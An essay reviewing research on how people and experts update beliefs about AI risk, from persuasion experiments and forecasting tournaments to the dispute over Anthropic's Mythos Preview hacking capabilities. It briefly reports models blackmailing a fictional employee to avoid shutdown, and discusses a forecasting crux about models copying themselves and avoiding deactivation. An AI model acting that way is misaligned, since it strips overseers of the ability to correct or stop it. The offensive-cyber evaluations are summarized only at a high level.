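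Kahan and colleagues suggest that people form beliefs that keep them on good terms with their friends. An oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may find that his coworkers avoid him, and his opinion has no effect on the climate. Knowledgeable people are better at finding arguments for the view their friends hold. Psychologists call forming beliefs in this way motivated reasoning. Kahan and colleagues offered it only as their best provisional explanation and wanted experiments to test it.

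Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used a large national survey to test how general the pattern is. People with more education or scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over stem-cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, although the climate analysis covered only 141 respondents. They found no such difference for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which were controversial but had not become part of America's larger political and religious conflicts.

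They also doubted that motivated reasoning explains everything. Other surveys had found wide gaps in opinion among people who merely thought they knew a lot about science. Thinking so doesn't make anyone better at constructing arguments, so overconfidence might be the explanation for these people. Someone with a degree may feel entitled to a firm opinion on evolution whether or not they know much about it, and firmer opinions on both sides widen the gap.

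*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning (2021)* argues that the experiments that seem to support Kahan's explanation often fail to separate people's political identity from their prior beliefs about the facts. For example, a conservative who dismisses a study showing rapid warming may be protecting his standing among conservatives, or he may have read a great deal that makes the study look implausible to him. In the second case, he is doing roughly what Bayes' rule recommends, though perhaps with bad information.

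McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023), found very little disagreement between parties across a wide range of contentious scientific issues. They also found that people who reasoned better generally held more pro-science beliefs. They concluded that teaching basic science and critical thinking would do more good than worrying about ideology. Their findings are compatible with Drummond and Fischhoff's if a few issues, like climate change, have taken on a political meaning that most scientific questions lack.

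These findings are consistent with the experiments on parallel movement, because Kahan's survey and Drummond and Fischhoff's compare different people and do not track how anyone's views change. As Dorst describes, a person can respond sensibly to each study a researcher gives them, yet their views can still diverge from other people's over twenty years of choosing what to read. The surveys can't distinguish this process from motivated reasoning, but the remedies differ. Someone who has read mostly one side needs different reading, while someone who holds a view to protect a friendship needs a way to change their mind without losing the friend.

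### Headlines and arguments about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

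Headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

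So worrying about one danger doesn't seem to make the public worry less about the other. That answers only part of the complaint, which is often about legislators and journalists, whose time is limited. The published results are also averages for everyone who read a given set of headlines, so they don't show whether people who were already alarmed reacted differently from others.

A rougher set of polls suggests that people respond quite differently to an argument when it comes with counterarguments. AI Impacts, a research group, asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, showed them one argument for the danger, and then asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them,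 and many of those who lowered them called the argument fairly compelling. In the main round of 500 people, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

Some people in the first round had good reason to become calmer, because they had read the case against the danger as well as the case for it. The result may therefore not be backfire, although it looks like it. The published arguments, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, set out numbered premises and then "selected counterarguments", so the objections come last. AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to rounds, and the first round was very small.

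The responses were also very noisy. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. As a control, AI Impacts included an "argument" that AI might contribute substantially to music production, presented as a reason to fear for humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader commenting on the post suggested an explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of experts' credence in extinction, while participants began with an average of 24%, so anyone above 5% who trusted the experts had reason to lower their estimate.

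### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after the event.

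Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much they said they had heard about the subject before:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
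| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups arrived with similar estimates, but after an evening of shared argument, those less familiar with the arguments were more worried than the rest. This is probably because people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account, while newcomers were hearing them for the first time. The fall in experts' estimates comes from just two people and could easily be chance.

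The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. There was no control group, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room with worried people or answering the same question twice. The audience survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people Soares had just persuaded might well have felt they had known little before. The study also can't show whether the change lasted, which Nyhan's examples give good reason to doubt.

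### What people care about, and a better test

Persuading people that a risk is real may not make them act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the strongest themes, while existential risk was the weakest in every demographic group. The researchers, who work on AI-risk communication, designed the test to find out what would mobilize people, so it doesn't measure what people believe. In their surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI low among the world's problems. Men and richer people were more optimistic about AI than women and poorer people.

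Those divisions matter because opinions about AI risk could become markers of group identity, as opinions about climate change did. If that happens, Drummond and Fischhoff's results suggest that the best-informed members of the public will disagree most, and that publishing more technical detail won't help much. There is less reason to expect this if AI remains more like genetically modified food, which people argue about outside the main political conflict.

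These studies used headlines, general arguments and campaign messages, and people may respond differently to a specific result from a laboratory or a government institute. A direct experiment would record people's views, then show some of them a real finding, such as AISI's account of its July incident, and show the others nothing. It would ask both groups for their views again immediately afterward and a few weeks later. Half of those who saw the finding should also see the strongest published criticism of it, because alarming safety results rarely reach the public without someone dismissing them.

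## What happened when experts examined the same evidence

Most people in those experiments spent a few minutes reading a few pages of evidence. Specialists and skilled forecasters have spent weeks on the evidence about AI, some of them debating people who interpreted it differently. They came to understand each other's reasoning well, but their estimates of the most serious risk hardly changed.

### A tournament and its sequel

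From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people with opposing views on threats to humanity could change one another's forecasts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), 169 people took part. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

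The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers gave participants an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

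Some readers of these results thought the participants hadn't tried hard enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design or carry out a study together. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

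The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Over the eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio fell from 250 to about 167, so the groups converged slightly by either measure.

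The arguments explain little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well either. At the end, everyone wrote down the best arguments for both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched the opponents' own. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make developers careless. A few people still complained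 that the other side had misunderstood them. Other adversarial collaborations have ended similarly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), 29 scholars who had completed one most often reported a deeper understanding of the problem and no clear winner.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. They turned 33 into questions that each person spent about ten minutes on, and gave four a more careful treatment of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. Those two answers and the person's current estimate of the chance of catastrophe determine how likely it would be if the event didn't happen.

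Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to her current 25%, as Bayes' rule requires: 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

The score for such a question is how much she can expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty. If she gives a claim probability *p*, her uncertainty is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when she is certain and highest at 50%. With base-10 logarithms, it is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%.

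- Expected uncertainty after the answer: 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264 = 0.231
- Expected reduction: 0.244 − 0.231 = 0.013

Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.244 of her uncertainty, so the question is worth about 5% as much as knowing the outcome. The best available question for the median concerned participant was roughly this good. For the median sceptic, the best question was worth nearly 10% as much as knowing the outcome, but sceptics who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% have much less uncertainty to remove.

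Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. A different score would have ranked the questions differently. With so few participants, much of the ranking could also be due to chance, although a handful of questions stayed near the top when the researchers allowed for this.

### What the best shared crux could do

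The researchers also calculated how far the answer to each question would narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant, because a question can matter a great deal to one person without bringing two people closer together. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It was the most promising crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

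The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers call Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

An alarming finding would move Yael's and Blake's estimates further apart. Both would become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02. Their estimates would move closer together if nobody had found these abilities by 2030, because Yael would be somewhat reassured.

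To estimate the expected gap, the researchers combined the pair's two probabilities of a yes into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Using that probability to average the 30.3-point gap after a yes and the 19.2-point gap after a no gives about 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap. The study's headline figure, that the best crux would close about 5% of the disagreement, comes from its logarithmic measure, which puts the reduction at 5.35%.

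Even this small figure depends on the blending. Yael can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction, and Blake's view hardly changes whatever the result, so under Yael's probabilities the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Under Blake's probabilities, it falls to about 20.9. The study's predicted narrowing comes from Blake's view that the alarming finding is less likely than Yael thinks.

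Some sceptics were more open to changing their minds than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but gave that answer only a 1% chance. Sceptics this confident can't expect to move much, because someone at 0.1% who is reasoning consistently can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. The date matters too, since things could still go wrong in the seventy years after 2030.

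Not everyone would agree on what a yes meant, either. Some concerned participants said a yes would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators could catch such abilities in time. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities "only barely". The wording about deactivation is also ambiguous. A model might only need to start spare copies of itself with several cloud companies, or it might have to do something much harder, such as break into secured computing centres. The agents' actions on the live internet in AISI's July incident would not settle the question by themselves, because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities.

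Some answers would probably widen the gap. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. One explained that the researchers thought so differently from him that their opinions would carry no more weight with him after they changed their minds than before. Each side mostly trusted people like itself, and the sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

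Participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Members of both camps disagreed among themselves. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control AI, so their likelihood ratios fell on opposite sides of 1.

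The groups were much closer on the distant future. The median chance they gave that AI able to outperform people at most economically relevant mental work would exist by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. The concerned participants placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

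### The forecasts that have come due

One way out of the deadlock would be to see who had been right so far and trust their judgement about the rest. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, four of which concerned AI's scores on two academic benchmarks and a reading test, and its first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

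| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Someone deciding whose view of AI to trust could compare the two groups' forecasts using likelihood ratios. The Olympiad result was nearly four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The four ratios multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts if the results were independent. They aren't, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them, so the true combined ratio may not be much higher than the ratio for a single question.

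This advantage was also confined to AI. Across all resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by predicting no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

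The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The test was weak, with only 38 questions spread over several subjects. Still, given this result, neither concerned experts nor superforecasters can cite their skill at forecasting as proof that they are right about how likely extinction is.

### Asking the same people again

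The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public rather than setting them against each other. It runs in repeated waves and sometimes repeats a question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first such repeat. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, participants predicted how much AI would matter by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

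| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, but the public fell further behind the experts, and that gap grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Every group moved in the same direction, which looks like the parallel movement in Guess and Coppock's experiments, except that the groups moved by different amounts.

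Individual forecasts changed more than the averages show. Over nine months of rapid AI progress, 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The superforecasters had been the slowest group to expect progress, but by 2026 they gave the earliest median date, 2028, for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. All three groups also predicted the length of task that models would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, and their medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

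LEAP can't establish that events changed people's minds where argument couldn't, because it has no control group, and nobody could have kept a set of AI experts from hearing about AI for nine months. Participants may have changed their minds because of new models, a colleague's opinion, the panel's earlier published results, or thinking about the same question a second time. The adversarial collaboration had no control group either. Predicting how much AI will matter is also different from predicting how dangerous it will be, so superforecasters could come to expect AI to be as important as electricity without becoming more worried about extinction.

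The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the next wave, which covered risk and ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Evidently, a group with many sceptics about extinction can still expect serious accidents. Despite its lower figure, the public was the least optimistic about AI, with only 42% expecting its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

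The experts also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause more than a tenth of humanity to die within a five-year period. They put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

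Forecasters in this wave drew opposite lessons from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. They were asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the initial release of a model on safety grounds. Those who expected this soon thought the decision showed that models had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. Those who expected it later thought such voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. The US government's action against Fable 5, soon after the survey closed, didn't count because the model had already been released.

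LEAP's first wave of questions described three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Critics objected that people who expected less than this had no option that fit, and that calling so much progress "slow" would influence everyone else's answers. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the closest scenario, and that some thought the slow one had already come true. People who disagree that much about the present will mean different things by the same answer about 2030.

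After a second criticism, the institute corrected the wording of its results. It had asked what share of the panel would choose each picture in 2030, but first presented the answers as probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" will answer 30% whether they are 51% sure or 99% sure. The format of a question can also greatly affect the answers when the probabilities are small. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was one in 15 million when people were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as being struck by lightning. No new evidence in any of these studies has changed anyone's estimate by nearly as much.

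### What kind of disagreement is left

Sceptics may doubt AI risk because they are unfamiliar with safety research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group tended to know less about safety research. Among respondents unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea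 well.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the link is weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in which he took part.

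The survey also included a small experiment. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people responded to the warnings much as they did to the news article. Because the texts took only a few minutes to read, the experiment is a poor test of the idea that ignorance is the cause. The sceptics of 2023 provide a better test, because they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the case for concern, and still weren't persuaded.

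In 2023, the remaining disagreement between the two sides was mostly about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. A new test result is easy to reconcile with either view.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a very different source, interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these by type: factual (what is true now), forecast (what will be true), causal (what leads to what) and evaluative (what is desirable). They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, those that don't follow from another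 disagreement.

| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. In the debate over existential risk, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, so guests mostly cited facts that their opponents accepted. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and largely agree about today's technology. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

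Shared safety evidence consists mainly of facts about present models, so on these figures it directly addresses about a fifth of the dispute over existential risk. It can bear on forecasts and causal claims only through a further argument about what today's models reveal about later ones. Koçak and colleagues think forecasts can change as evidence accumulates and research can narrow causal disagreements. Progress of this kind seems more likely on jobs, where nearly half the disagreement is about forecasts and employment figures will arrive every month, than on existential risk, where nobody can safely test whether people can recover from losing control of AI.

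Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, argued that AI companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements. He doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good she was trying to measure, and a larger trial of the app wouldn't answer that question.

Experts are divided in several ways. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The specialists agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus 81% of the time when the typical rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately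 vulnerable".

Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement over who is vulnerable as largely empirical, so that better data could settle it, and disagreement over who is responsible as largely normative. Two specialists can know exactly how a disaster would unfold and still differ on whether the company that rented out the computers should be held responsible. On severity, the specialists differed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. People can base their estimates for cybercrime on its history, but misaligned AI has no comparable record.

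Some of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes only from different definitions. The Delphi specialists gave AI's dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, whereas LEAP's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if progress is rapid. But "catastrophe" meant a million deaths or $100 billion in losses in the Delphi study, and the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity in LEAP. The Delphi specialists also rated only the risks they worked on, which they may well take more seriously than other people do.

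The small share of disagreement about existential risk attributed to values may be an underestimate, because podcast guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated and the language models had to infer them. But the 2023 participants had two months to discover a clash of values, and some sceptics were close to the other side on what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

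## Two published findings and the disputes that followed

Survey and tournament organizers choose their questions in advance, but nobody does this when a developer publishes an alarming result, so people argue about whichever part seems most important or doubtful to them. Two of Anthropic's findings set off long public arguments of this kind. In 2025 the company reported that models would blackmail a fictional employee to prevent their shutdown, which is a claim about propensity. In April 2026 it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at breaking into software for a general release, which is a claim about capability. The capability dispute started later but got much closer to an answer, and most of that progress took about two months.

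### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, to help them fix flaws in their software before similar models spread.

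Some people took this as a warning, but others suspected it was advertising. A company that calls its product too powerful to sell is also praising it, and Anthropic decided who could check the claim. Ben had the same suspicion about alarming results in general.

AISI was one of the few outsiders with access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the model a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI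 concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

### The sceptics' evidence

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, responded within two days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported an experiment on two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort isolated the faulty code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised the first flaw. The second was subtler, and only one model explained it in full. Fort argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model, and that Anthropic had overstated how much depended on Mythos.

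Recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. A reader also pointed out that one of Fort's models still reported a flaw when given the repaired code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the faulty and the repaired versions. All six reported a flaw in the faulty code every time, but three also reported one in the repaired code every time, and only one model was right throughout. For those three, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was no evidence that the code was flawed. A model that behaved this way across a program with 10,000 functions and one flaw would raise 10,000 alarms. Fort published these results himself, and he had already said that his experiments did not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own. He thinks a good system built around the model can filter out the errors.

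Mythos Preview was tested on real software when it scanned curl, a data-transfer program that runs in most phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, accepted an offer of the scan and received the report on 6 May. According to his *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team kept one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already prompted two or three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than those tools, and he called the excitement "primarily marketing".

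Stenberg acknowledged that this was one program and that the model might do better elsewhere. curl is also among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so a short list could mean that few flaws were left. That explanation looks weaker now, because by late May the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, as security researchers using AI sent in more than one report a day. The scan had presumably missed most of the twelve. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because many people had been searching with many tools for weeks, while the Mythos Preview result came from one scan run by someone outside the project.

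Other sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. OpenAI had launched it and no catastrophe had followed. The similar scores might mean that Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic believed, or that GPT-5.5 was more dangerous than OpenAI believed and a few weeks was too short a time to show it.

### How a review sorted the evidence

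In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on both sides in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reconciles much of it by showing that people were often talking about different things.

For a start, there were two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI's first tests used an early one, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. AISI later tested a newer version as well, and published the comparison in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

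| Model | Company network | Industrial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 did match the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first. The newer version's lead on the company network is not conclusive by itself. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good, ten attempts each would still give the newer version a lead that large more than one time in ten. But the newer version also completed the second simulation, which no other model had done, and that makes luck a less likely explanation.

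Many of the benchmarks were also saturated, with the best models already near the highest possible score. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in one popular benchmark described the flaw too vaguely to be solved, so even a perfect model would score only around 95%. Two models can both score close to that and still differ greatly on harder tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploitation was hard enough to measure it. Academic researchers published two harder tests over the following weeks. On one of them, Mythos Preview built a complete working attack for 21 of 41 known browser flaws. Only one other model built any, and it built two with the help of private tooling. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic and ran the company's models themselves, but they gave the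 transcripts to the academics who built the benchmark, who verified the results.

Epoch AI's most useful distinction was between finding a flaw and exploiting it. An attacker has to do both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both. Most of the sceptics' evidence concerned finding flaws. Fort's models recognised flaws and described how an attack might work, but didn't have to carry one out, and Stenberg counted what a scan found.

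To measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a large improvement.

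A lead of seven months also means that, if the trend held, other leading models would reach the same level around November 2026. Cheng and colleagues, writing in May, similarly expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Restricting the model was therefore a way to give defenders several months to a year. This claim is more modest and much easier to defend than the one many sceptics were attacking.

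### What the review left open

Finding flaws was harder to judge, because no test of it left room for higher scores. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed and found about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. This increase is weak evidence that the new model was better at finding flaws, because the partners had also received up to $100 million in credits to search with, and older models might have found as many with the same money.

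The partners' accounts were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. These accounts call for some caution because Anthropic chose the companies and subsidised their work. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Epoch AI could not say how much more the model would find on a fixed budget. Testing an older and a newer model on the same code with the same budget, and counting the confirmed flaws, could settle that.

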